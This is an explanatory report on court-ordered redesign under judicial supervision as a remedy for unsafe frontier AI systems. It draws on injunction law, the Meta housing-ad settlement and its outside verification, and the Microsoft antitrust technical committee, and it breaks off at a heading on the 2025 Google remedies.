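# Court-supervised redesign as a possible remedy for unsafe frontier AI systems

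## What it means for a court to supervise the redesign of an AI system

Court-supervised redesign is a legal remedy in which a court orders a company to change how its product works and keeps authority over the case while someone checks the change. The more familiar remedies are damages, which compensate for past harm but leave the product unchanged, and bans, which take the product off the market. Redesign keeps the product in use in an altered form, and the judge stays involved for months or years because nobody can tell on the day of the order whether the change will work.

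US courts have supervised changes to advertising software, operating systems and a power grid. A frontier AI system is harder to supervise. It consists of a general-purpose AI model, among the most capable of its time, and the software and safeguards through which people use it. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from developing new models without independent approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

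### From lawsuit to order

A plaintiff can get such an order by winning or by settling. If a judge or jury finds that the company broke the law, the plaintiff can ask the judge for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something, enforceable by penalties for contempt. If the two sides settle, a judge can enter their agreement as a court order, called a consent decree (or, in some courts, a consent judgment), and a company that breaks it faces the same penalties. A settlement that no judge enters as an order is only a contract, so a plaintiff who thinks the company has broken it generally has to sue again.

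Winning does not by itself entitle a plaintiff to an injunction. The leading authority is *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces in full. MercExchange held a patent on a method for running an online market, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused an injunction on reasoning that would have ruled one out for many patent holders. The appeals court reversed him, applying its own general rule that an injunction follows infringement in all but exceptional cases. The Supreme Court rejected both shortcuts. A plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction must show four things:

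- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money and other ordinary legal remedies cannot make up for that injury;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
- the order would not harm the public interest.

The trial judge then has discretion, and an appeals court steps in only if the judge has abused it.

In a case about a dangerous AI system, the first two factors may be fairly easy to meet, since money does not undo a death. The other two are harder, because a great many people use the same model for harmless work. Justice Kennedy, in a separate opinion that three other justices joined, worried about plaintiffs who hold a patent on one small component and threaten an injunction against the whole product as leverage over licence fees. Similarly, a plaintiff whose complaint concerns one feature of a chatbot will find it easier to justify an order about that feature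 than an order that stops the service.

Courts can also act before trial, and Florida is asking for this kind of provisional order. In federal court, a preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side. The plaintiff, unless it is the federal government, must also put up security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the defendant agrees to extend it.

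### What the order has to contain

A federal injunction ordering a company to redesign an AI system must comply with Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal courts. The rule requires every injunction to give its reasons, state its terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document (University of Iowa, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). State courts have their own rules, some closely modeled on the federal one. Texas took its version from Rule 65(d) (South Texas College of Law, *Rule 683. Form and Scope of Injunction or Restraining Order*).

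Appeals courts enforce the requirement that injunctions be specific, including in software cases. Carl Zeiss Meditec accused a competitor, Topcon Medical Systems, of misusing its trade secrets and won a preliminary injunction. Judge Linn (2022), writing for the appeals court, vacated one paragraph of it because the wording left unclear whether, and how far, Topcon had to stop using two of its own software products. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, found that an order requiring a university to "preserve" its women's sports teams while a case was pending was not specific enough. An order to "make the model safe" would very likely fail for the same reason. Under the wording of the rule, an order to follow the developer's own published safety policy would too, unless the order itself stated what the policy requires.

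The order binds the company, its officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It does not stop a rival from offering a similar product.

A court order can specify a result, a design feature or a process. A *performance order* sets a measured result and leaves the method to the defendant. For example, it might require a developer to ensure that its model gives usable help with a cyberattack in fewer than one in a thousand attempts on a stated test. The settlement over housing advertisements on Facebook included a target of this general type. A *design order* names the feature to add, change or remove, as when a judge requires a developer to cut off an AI agent's access to the open internet. A *process order* requires steps such as testing, documentation or sign-off, without fixing the result. It might require the developer to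 give an outside laboratory two weeks with each new model and answer its findings in writing before release.

The type of order a court chooses determines how to check compliance. Checking a performance order means repeating a measurement, which does little to resolve a dispute unless both sides trust the measure. Compliance with a design order is usually easier to verify, because the required feature is either present or absent, but a company can comply fully and still sell a dangerous product. Process orders work best when technology is changing, but a company can complete every required step without fixing anything. A single decree can combine all three types of order.

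### The reviewer, and what happens when the parties disagree

Judges rarely have the time or training to inspect software themselves, so an order of this kind usually provides for an independent reviewer to check compliance. Depending on the order, the reviewer is called a monitor, auditor, assessor or technical committee.

One way to appoint such a person is under Rule 53, which governs what lawyers call special masters: people whom a judge appoints to carry out defined tasks for the court. GovInfo, the federal government's publishing service, carries the rule together with its drafters' notes. A judge may appoint a master

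- to perform duties to which the parties consent;
- to help with fact-finding in a trial without a jury, if some exceptional condition or a difficult calculation warrants it; or
- to handle matters before or after trial that no available judge of the district can address effectively and in time.

Supervision of a redesign would normally rest on consent or on the last ground. The drafters thought a master appropriate where "a complex decree requires complex policing", particularly if a party has resisted. They also accepted that a master enforcing a decree might investigate in ways that judges traditionally do not. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, also covers framing and monitoring decrees in its guide to masters in scientific and technical cases. State practice can be very similar. *Rule 53. Masters*, from the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes,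 follows the wording of the federal rule almost exactly.

The Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals' *Appointing Orders* describes the appointing order as the fundamental document for the master's powers, limits and responsibilities. Under Rule 53, the order must specify the master's duties, including any investigation, and when the master may talk privately with the judge or with one side. It must also cover record-keeping, deadlines and pay. The parties usually pay the master, and the judge can charge a larger share to the side whose conduct made the master necessary. A master must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as a judge, unless the parties and the court agree to waive a conflict.

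Rule 53 lets a master compel evidence when holding a hearing, but it has no provision on access to a company's computer systems. In an AI case, the judge's order would have to specify which test results, staff and internal logs the master may access, and whether the master may run the model with its safeguards switched off.

The master files reports with the court and sends each party a copy, unless the judge orders otherwise. The drafters' notes allow for sealing a report in some circumstances, and a judge might well seal one that explained how to defeat a safeguard. Either side then has 21 days to object, unless the court sets a different time. The judge decides objections about facts and law without deferring to the master, so the judge may still have to resolve technical disputes that the master was appointed to handle. With the court's approval, the parties can agree to a lighter form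 of review for findings of fact, but not for conclusions of law.

If the company disobeys, a master can impose lesser sanctions but can only recommend contempt to the judge. Contempt commonly means fines that grow until the party complies. If a party fails to perform a specific act, Rule 70 also lets the court appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. This works well for signing over a deed but looks impractical for retraining an AI model, since the substitute would need the developer's model, computers and probably its engineers.

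### Changing and ending the order

An appeal does not automatically suspend an injunction, although a court may suspend it during the appeal. The company therefore usually has to start complying at once. Over the years, the facts may change from those the judge considered. Rule 60(b)(5), in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*, allows a court to release a party from a judgment when "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable".

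The Supreme Court explained when a court may change a consent decree in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Prisoners had sued over conditions in a Boston jail that dated from 1848. In 1979 officials agreed to build a new jail with 309 single cells, relying on a forecast that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226, but the number rose. In 1985 the trial court allowed a larger jail as long as it kept single cells. In 1989, while the jail was still under construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The trial judge refused, reasoning that only a "grievous wrong" could justify a change.

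The Supreme Court held that this standard was too strict. A party that wants to modify such a decree must show a significant change in facts or law, and then that the modification is suitably tailored to that change. A change in facts can qualify if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it unchanged would harm the public. Inconvenience alone does not qualify, and an event that the party actually anticipated when it signed the decree ordinarily does not either.

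That last limit could cause trouble in AI. A developer that signs a decree about one model, knowing that it will replace the model within a year, will struggle to present the replacement as a change in circumstances. It would do better to have the decree specify from the start what happens when a new model arrives. In the jail case, the parties had made the entire architectural plan part of the decree, so any change to the plan technically required a change to the decree. The Court observed that parties can avoid this problem by not entering an overly detailed decree, but Rule 65(d) calls for detail.

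*Rufo* concerned a public institution, and it is less clear how far a company can rely on its flexible test. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, described lower courts as divided over how far the test extended to other decrees, such as those that settle antitrust cases. The wording of Rule 60(b)(5) does not distinguish between public institutions and companies.

If an order sets an end date, it ends then. Otherwise, the company can ask the judge to end it by arguing that the company has done everything the order required or that keeping the order in place would no longer be equitable.

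### What a settlement can avoid

If the parties settle, they avoid a trial, and the plaintiff does not have to meet the four-factor test in *eBay*, which concerns relief for a plaintiff who has won. A special master is also easier to appoint, because consent is a sufficient ground under Rule 53, though the judge may still refuse. The parties can agree, with the court's approval, that the master's findings of fact will be final. A settlement may also give the plaintiff more than a judge would have ordered without the other side's consent, as the Court noted in *Rufo*. But the plaintiff has to bargain for these terms, since the company can refuse any it dislikes and go to trial.

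The parties cannot agree to waive the requirement for specific terms. Rule 65(d) imposes it on every order granting an injunction, and a judge can hardly punish a company for breaking a term whose meaning nobody can determine. The parties can write their own amendment procedure and end date into a decree, but under Rule 60(b)(5) either of them may still ask the judge to modify it if circumstances change enough.

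### The parts of an AI system that an order could reach

A developer can change several parts of a frontier AI system, and it makes decisions about them at different stages. The earliest decisions concern training data, the text, code and images from which the model learns. A court could require a developer to exclude certain material, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen. Such an order would come too late for an existing model, unless the developer trains a replacement from scratch or finds a way to suppress what the model has learned.

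The first and largest round of training produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. The developer then trains it further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding responses that human raters or other AI models score highly. The model learns much of its manner during this later training, and also learns to refuse some requests. A court could require the developer to do more of this training, aimed at a particular behaviour.

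Other parts of the system sit outside the model. Filters are programs that check users' requests or the model's answers and block some of them. Tools let the model do things other than produce text, such as browse the web, run code or send email. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task largely on its own. The developer decides which tools it gets and what it may do with them. Monitoring means recording how people use the system and how the model behaves, so that staff can spot problems and close an account or stop a task.

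The last step is deciding whether to release the model, to whom, and under what conditions. An order covering only public release would leave the developer free to run the model internally, so a plaintiff worried about accidents during development would need to ask for a broader order.

For a court it matters a good deal whether an order concerns a filter or the model's learned behaviour. A filter is a separate component. Engineers can add one without retraining the model, run the same thousand requests with and without it, and remove it if it blocks the wrong things. (Many filters are themselves small AI models and make mistakes of their own, but a reviewer can still test them separately.)

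Learned behaviour arises from billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts together, so it has no separate place in the system where engineers could find the line that causes a bad answer and delete it. They can train the model further and measure whether the behaviour has become rarer. The extra training may have side effects, such as a model that starts to refuse harmless requests. A good score on the test questions is only partial evidence of how the model will answer questions that nobody thought to include.

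A judge can order a filter much as they could order a guard on a machine. To change learned behaviour, the judge can require a particular kind of training but cannot know in advance what it will achieve, so the order will probably also have to require a measured result or a programme of testing. Filters are seriously limited, however, because the model behind the filter keeps its abilities, and anyone who gets around the filter or runs the model without it can use them.

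Four difficulties recur in attempts to use this remedy. There may be no agreed measure of whether a frontier AI system is safe enough. Developers replace their models quickly, so a court order can outlast the model it was written for. A reviewer would need technical knowledge and inside access that few outsiders have. And a judge with no technical training may have to choose between experts who disagree about how large a risk is.

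## Housing advertisements on Facebook: a redesign measured by an agreed number

*United States v. Meta Platforms*, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, is the clearest discrimination case in which a company rebuilt an algorithm under outside review. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. The department filed a settlement the same day.

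The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the lawsuit as the government's first over algorithmic bias under the Act. According to the Clearinghouse, the complaint challenged three practices. Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected traits such as race. It offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, partly on the basis of those traits. Meta's software also relied partly on those traits when it chose which people in the advertiser's audience would see an ad.

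The first two practices were fairly easy to deal with. Meta agreed to stop using the look-alike tool for housing ads by the end of 2022 and not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected groups. Both terms are design orders, which are simple to check.

The third practice was harder to fix, because a platform cannot stop choosing who sees an ad. A landlord might target an ad at every adult in a city, and the software might still show it mostly to white users because it predicts that they are more likely to click. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the people who aren't shown the ad will probably never know it existed.

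Meta denied any wrongdoing, and the court entered the settlement as a final judgment on June 27, 2022. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. That sum is trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the remedy consisted almost entirely of the redesign.

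### What the system measures

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads. The VRS is meant to narrow the gap between an ad's eligible audience and its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last thirty days. The actual audience is the part of that group to whom Meta showed the housing ad.

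The comparison uses impressions, and an impression is one display of an ad to one user. To set the baseline, Meta weights each eligible person by the number of ads that person saw in the last thirty days, so heavy users count for more. It then compares each group's share of the baseline with its share of the housing ad's impressions:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

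The court papers call this measure the Earth Mover's Distance. It is the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two distributions to match.

Suppose a landlord's ad has an eligible audience of 10,000 women and 10,000 men. Over the last thirty days, the women saw 300 ads each on average and the men saw 200. The women account for 3 million of the 5 million impressions, so the baseline is 60% women and 40% men, although the two groups are the same size. The ad then receives 2,000 impressions, of which 960 (48%) go to women and 1,040 (52%) to men. The variance is ½ × (12% + 12%) = 12%. Moving 40 impressions from men to women would reduce it to 10%, and moving 140 would reduce it to 5%.

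For race and ethnicity, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Users report their sex in their profiles, but Meta has no record of their race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census statistics to estimate how likely a person with a given surname and ZIP code is to belong to each group. Meta does this in batches and keeps only totals for each ad, according to its technical paper on the system, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It also adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy, to make it hard to trace them back to an individual.

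### How the system changes who sees an ad

When ad space opens up on someone's screen, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads that could fill it. Each ad's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a score for the quality of the user's experience. VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by a factor that makes the ad more or less likely to win. In the version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe, the upward factor is large enough to put a housing ad at the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward factor puts it at the bottom about 85% of the time.

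The program that chooses between these factors receives a numerical summary of the user's activity on the platform and the direction of the ad's current gap, for example that too few impressions are going to women. It does not receive the user's sex or race. Meta trained it by rewarding upward adjustments that sent impressions to underserved groups, as measured by noisy group totals. One such program handles sex and another race. If they disagree, the system makes no upward adjustment.

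Meta presents this indirect route as a way to protect privacy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the fair point that, if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the demographic variables directly.

In a two-week trial on Meta's live platforms, the version that could adjust bids both up and down cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race, compared with a control group. In simulation, the reductions had been 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the overhead of running the system live and to a simulator that imitates the real auction imperfectly.

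### The targets

The settlement contained no numerical target when the judge entered it. The two sides were to meet every month while Meta developed and tested VRS, and to agree on targets by December 16, 2022. If they failed, the whole settlement would become void at the end of the year and each side would return to its earlier legal position. This put pressure on both, because Meta risked a revived lawsuit and the government risked losing the concessions it had won.

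After a short extension, the parties reported their agreement on January 9, 2023 in a joint letter to Judge John Koeltl, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), which the court then adopted as an order. The targets concern what the parties call coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no higher than a stated threshold. They rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed at the December level until the end of the term. The last two columns below give the coverage that the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, verified for two of the reporting periods in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

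| Ads and trait | Variance at most | Target, Apr 30, 2023 | Target, Aug 31, 2023 | Target, Dec 31, 2023 | Result, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions, sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, race | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 85.5% |
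| Over 1,000 impressions, race | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions, sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions, sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions, race | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 75.6% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions, race | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 64.0% |

Even at the final level, 19% of the larger ads could miss the 10% threshold for race without putting Meta in breach, although the Fair Housing Act contains no such allowance. The parties agreed on these figures after discussing test results for six months, so the targets probably reflect what they thought the system could achieve more than how much skew they thought the law tolerates.

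### What Guidehouse checked

Guidehouse served as a reviewer under the parties' agreement rather than as a special master. Meta proposed the firm, the government consented, and Meta paid for its work. The agreement required a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness whom neither side had previously hired in the matter, and the judge would have chosen one if the parties had failed to agree. Guidehouse sent its findings to Meta and the Justice Department, and the court became involved only if there was a dispute.

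Reviews followed a four-month cycle. In the periods shown above, Meta delivered its figures about a month after the period ended, and Guidehouse published its verification a month after that. The U.S. Department of Justice lists five reports, from June and October 2023 and March, June and October 2024, and an update to the fifth in December 2024. Missing a target did not trigger an automatic fine, but Meta had to explain the likely cause and what it would do in response. Two misses in a row would have allowed either side to start the dispute procedure, which required at least sixty days of talks before the government could take an alleged violation to the judge.

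Guidehouse received counts of the eligible and actual audiences, broken down by sex and estimated race, for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. It used these counts to recalculate every variance and coverage figure. In both periods in the table, its results matched Meta's exactly, and Meta met every target.

A matching result shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but Meta supplied the counts, and Guidehouse had no data on individual users. To partly make up for this, Guidehouse invented a test population of about 10,000 people, with surnames and ZIP codes drawn from census data, and had Meta process it. Meta's race estimates differed from Guidehouse's by no more than about 23 people in any group, which was in line with the noise that Meta adds on purpose. This checked Meta's method but could not show that the counts Meta supplied for real ads were accurate.

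*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the arrangement on these grounds and recommends that reviewers also run their own test ads. The agreement gave the reviewer a right to any information necessary to verify compliance, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* stressed that the court would make the final decision on what Meta had to hand over. But the right covered only information about the agreed targets, so a reviewer who wondered whether those targets captured the harm had no clear basis for requesting the information needed to find out.

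### Errors in the race estimates

The race figures depend heavily on the probability cut-off Meta uses to assign people to racial groups. Meta assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%, and otherwise treats their race as unknown. Someone with a 55% probability of being Black therefore counts as Black, but would be left out of the calculation under a 60% cut-off.

Guidehouse tested both cut-offs on its invented population, without privacy noise. With the 50% cut-off, 96.0% of the test ads had a variance of 10% or less; with the 60% cut-off, only 59.5% did. The ads were artificial, so these numbers are weak evidence of the real level of skew on Facebook, but a difference that large would have decided whether Meta passed. A higher cut-off classifies people more accurately but leaves more of them out. Guidehouse accepted the 50% cut-off because it is common in research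 and in the financial industry, where 50% to 60% is the usual range.

The privacy noise also affects the measured variance. When Meta processed the same artificial data thirty times, the variance it calculated for one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. Meta replied that the noise usually makes an ad look more skewed than it is, which counts against the company. Guidehouse's test was consistent with this, as average coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 96.0% to 85.3% once Meta added noise. In its 2024 report, Guidehouse identified conditions in which noise could instead help Meta, such as a cluster of ads just above a threshold, but concluded that they did not affect its verification for that period.

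### Costs, reach and what the measure misses

Imana and colleagues also tested VRS from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They bought each ad twice, labelling one copy as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and leaving the other unlabelled. The ads were for things like hair products and university courses rather than housing, because Meta may reject a housing ad without the label. They ran 36 pairs, half to study race and half to study sex, and spent $20 on each ad.

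VRS did what the order required. In all 18 pairs on race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. This evidence is limited because outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that ran with VRS. Their test shows that VRS moves ads' audiences towards a common mix of people, but they had to assume that this mix is the right one.

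In the same experiments, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average with VRS on, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, the gap between the two groups being compared narrowed while both saw less of the ad. The experiments were small and ran for a day each, but nothing in the agreed targets would have prevented this outcome. They included no limit on cost and no minimum for reach, and Guidehouse received no cost data.

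Imana and colleagues then tried splitting the budget equally among four groups defined by race and sex, and mostly reached more people in every group than VRS did. They present this as evidence that the extra cost was avoidable, and suggest that Meta could split budgets this way for advertisers. Meta would apparently then have to sort individual users by estimated race, which it designed VRS to avoid.

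The metric also counts impressions rather than people, so an ad that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times has an equal split, and would get the best possible score, zero, against an equal baseline. Coverage gives an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could in principle have met the targets while leaving its largest campaigns skewed. Using data on political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues show that this was possible, but not that Meta did it.

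The baseline can also hide unequal treatment. If an advertiser's choice of neighbourhoods excludes most Black residents, an ad shown to a representative share of the eligible audience will exclude them too. Timmaraju and colleagues defend the baseline by arguing that Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people, and that respecting the advertiser's remaining choices keeps ads relevant. Before the targets took effect, the government concluded that VRS would substantially reduce the variances it had complained about. The evidence supports that claim much better than the broader claim that more people would hear about homes.

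### The end of the court's oversight

Unless the parties or the court extended the term, Meta's duty to run VRS and meet the targets ended on June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether anyone sought an extension or whether Meta has kept the system running.

Meta had also voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where no court target applied. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair-product ad as a housing ad, about 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% they saw without VRS. This test of one ad on three audiences isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference beyond the software itself.

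### Why this order was checkable

The government's complaint about ad delivery concerned one measurable kind of harm, a difference between two audiences. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination by race and sex, so the parties knew what to compare. They then agreed on a 10% limit, and Guidehouse had to check only whether enough ads met it, not whether it was fair. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether unintended skew violates the Act. The 2026 settlement over teenagers on Facebook and Instagram also sets numerical error limits for an auditor to review, according to Biometric Update's *Meta agrees to enhanced age assurance in $18B settlement*. No equivalent measure exists for the harm an AI agent might do.

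The advertising system also stayed in service throughout, which helped. VRS adjusts bids after other software has predicted who will click, and the variance depends only on who was eligible to see the ad and who saw it. Meta could therefore replace its prediction models without making the targets obsolete. Each reporting period also produced a new table with a row of counts for each finished ad, so Guidehouse could calculate the result itself.

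## Microsoft and Google: technical committees supervising changing software

Guidehouse could check Meta's compliance using a formula and a table of counts, but reviewers in two large American competition cases over software had to understand the product itself. The courts therefore set up committees of technical experts with access to source code. The Justice Department and groups of states brought both cases, against Microsoft in 1998 and Google in 2020.

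### The limits an appeals court set in 1998

Shortly before the main Microsoft case, a smaller dispute led to an important decision on what a judge may delegate to an outside expert. Microsoft had agreed in a 1995 consent decree not to make computer manufacturers license its other products as a condition of getting Windows 95, although it could still develop "integrated products". It then required them to take its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. The Justice Department asked Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson to hold the company in contempt. He declined, but in December 1997 he issued a preliminary injunction against the practice and appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, as special master to propose findings on the facts and the law.

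In *United States v. Microsoft* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reversed both the injunction and Lessig's appointment. Microsoft had not had proper notice that the judge was considering an injunction. Lessig had been asked to work out what the decree meant and whether Microsoft had broken it. Those were the central questions in the case, and Microsoft had not consented to his deciding them. The court held that technical complexity did not justify giving them to someone other than a judge. The ruling leaves more room for a master who supervises an order after judgment, especially since Rule 53 was revised in 2003 to cover such work expressly.

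The D.C. Circuit also read the exception for integrated products broadly. Microsoft needed only a plausible claim that combining the browser with Windows brought some advantage. The court noted that antitrust scholars had long thought it undesirable for courts to oversee product design, and that an order that dampened innovation would work against the aims of competition law. An AI developer would cite this passage against a design order. The passage has less force in a safety case, because the purpose of the law there is to prevent injury and courts already decide whether a product's design is defective.

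### What Microsoft had to do

The main case accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. Judge Jackson ordered the company broken up. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit threw out that remedy but upheld the core of the monopoly finding. The Justice Department and nine states then settled. Judge Kollar-Kotelly explained in *Memorandum Opinion* that she still had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, as federal law requires for antitrust settlements.

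The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) left most of Windows as it was but ordered some design changes. For example, Microsoft had to let users and computer manufacturers hide Internet Explorer and choose a rival browser as the default. The judgment also barred Microsoft from retaliating against manufacturers that dealt with its competitors.

The duty to disclose communication protocols caused most of the trouble. When a Windows computer logs in to a server or opens a file stored there, the two machines follow these protocols, which set the format, order and timing of their messages and how to handle errors. Microsoft's own server software followed them, but a rival that did not know them could not build a server that worked equally well with Windows. The judgment gave Microsoft nine months from the day the parties submitted the settlement to make the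 protocols available to others on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Microsoft could withhold parts whose disclosure would compromise the security of systems such as antivirus or encryption software.

The drafters knew that Windows would change, so the protocol duty covered any protocol that Microsoft put into Windows on or after the date of submission, including those in new versions. The terms on browsers and similar programs covered named products "and their successors". For each new version of Windows, those terms applied to the Microsoft programs that existed seven months before the last test release. This worked because Microsoft released a new Windows every few years and distributed test versions well in advance.

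### The committee at Microsoft's headquarters

A three-person Technical Committee monitored Microsoft's compliance with the settlement. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. All had to be experts in software design and programming. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*, an archive of settlement documents, names the first nominees as Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter.

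The committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. On reasonable notice, it could interview employees, copy documents and use any system that employees could use. It could also study and interact with the source code. With the plaintiffs' approval, it could hire staff and consultants at Microsoft's expense. If Microsoft thought a bill was too high, it had to prove to the judge that the bill was unreasonable.

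The committee's members and staff had to keep what they learned confidential, and members could make no public statements about their work. Members reported to the plaintiffs every six months, and immediately if they suspected a violation. They could propose a way to resolve a complaint but could not impose it. The plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding, and its members could not testify. The plaintiffs would therefore have had to gather their own evidence of any violation, using their right to inspect Microsoft's code and records.

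Under these limits, the committee's members decided nothing for the court, so the D.C. Circuit's objection to Lessig's appointment did not apply to them. The limits probably also made it easier for Microsoft's engineers to speak openly. But they meant that the judge could not rely on the people who knew most about the software if the two sides had a dispute.

### Finding and counting the faults

A protocol document is good enough if a competent engineer who hasn't seen Microsoft's code can use it to write a program that works with Windows. An engineer can test this by writing the program, connecting it to Windows and checking the messages they exchange against the document. If the messages don't match it, the document is wrong or incomplete. The committee filed each fault as a "technical documentation issue", or TDI, for Microsoft to fix.

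By early 2006, more than three years into the judgment, Microsoft still had not produced adequate documentation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the plaintiffs told the judge that the company could not promptly turn the committee's work into better documents. Microsoft offered to let companies that licensed the protocols see the source code of its Windows server software at no extra cost. The plaintiffs thought this constructive but kept working on the documents. A status report in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2006) describes two committee projects to ensure the documentation was complete.

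In May 2006 the two sides presented a new plan, under which Microsoft would rewrite the documentation. The U.S. Department of Justice explained that the protocol duty would end in November 2009 instead of November 2007, and that Microsoft would not oppose a request from the plaintiffs for three more years. The original judgment had allowed only one extension, of up to two years, and only if the court found a pattern of willful and systematic violations. Because Microsoft agreed to the extra time, the plaintiffs did not have to prove such a pattern.

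The U.S. Department of Justice reported that Microsoft called the rewriting schedule "aggressive", with "virtually no buffer". The company delivered the new documents in batches. A report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007) found it encouraging that Microsoft was keeping up with the new TDIs, but warned that nobody could judge the quality of the documents until the committee did much more testing. The last of the originally scheduled batches arrived in 2008, according to *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2008).

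Redmond Channel Partner's *Feds Slog Through Windows 7 Documentation* (2009) reported that Microsoft gave the committee 30 new and 87 updated documents in December 2008 because of Windows 7, its next version of Windows. With so many documents to review, the committee decided that its engineers would find faults fastest by reading them directly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) changed the order again, and oversight continued until May 2011.

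The final stage was a plan with milestones for closing the remaining faults. The committee concentrated on TDIs that had been open for more than 180 days, work that the U.S. Department of Justice described as very time-consuming for both sides. During the last year, Microsoft reduced the number of these old TDIs to 28% of the level on April 30, 2010, missing its milestone by four TDIs. Judge Kollar-Kotelly held compliance hearings more often as the end approached. The committee feared losing its engineers before the work was done, so it set up a retention plan, under which 45 of the 47 eligible staff committed to staying until the end.

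Oversight lasted eight and a half years instead of the planned five. The three-member committee had a staff of 47, which was large given that by this stage most of the work concerned the single duty of accurately describing how existing software exchanged messages.

The TDI count was useful because each TDI was a specific claim about how Windows behaved, which both sides could check. But it was an imperfect measure. The count could rise because the documents were getting worse or because the committee was testing harder, and a trivial error added as much to the total as one that stopped a rival's product from working. The count also measured the documents rather than competition, so Microsoft could have closed every TDI without any rival gaining a customer.

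The committee also tested Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 extensively before release. It shared a bug-tracking system with Microsoft to deal with known problems under the judgment's rules on rival programs before Vista went on sale. This is a useful precedent for testing AI models before release because the reviewers worked on unfinished versions inside the company and reported faults while engineers could still fix them.

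### The Google remedies of 2025

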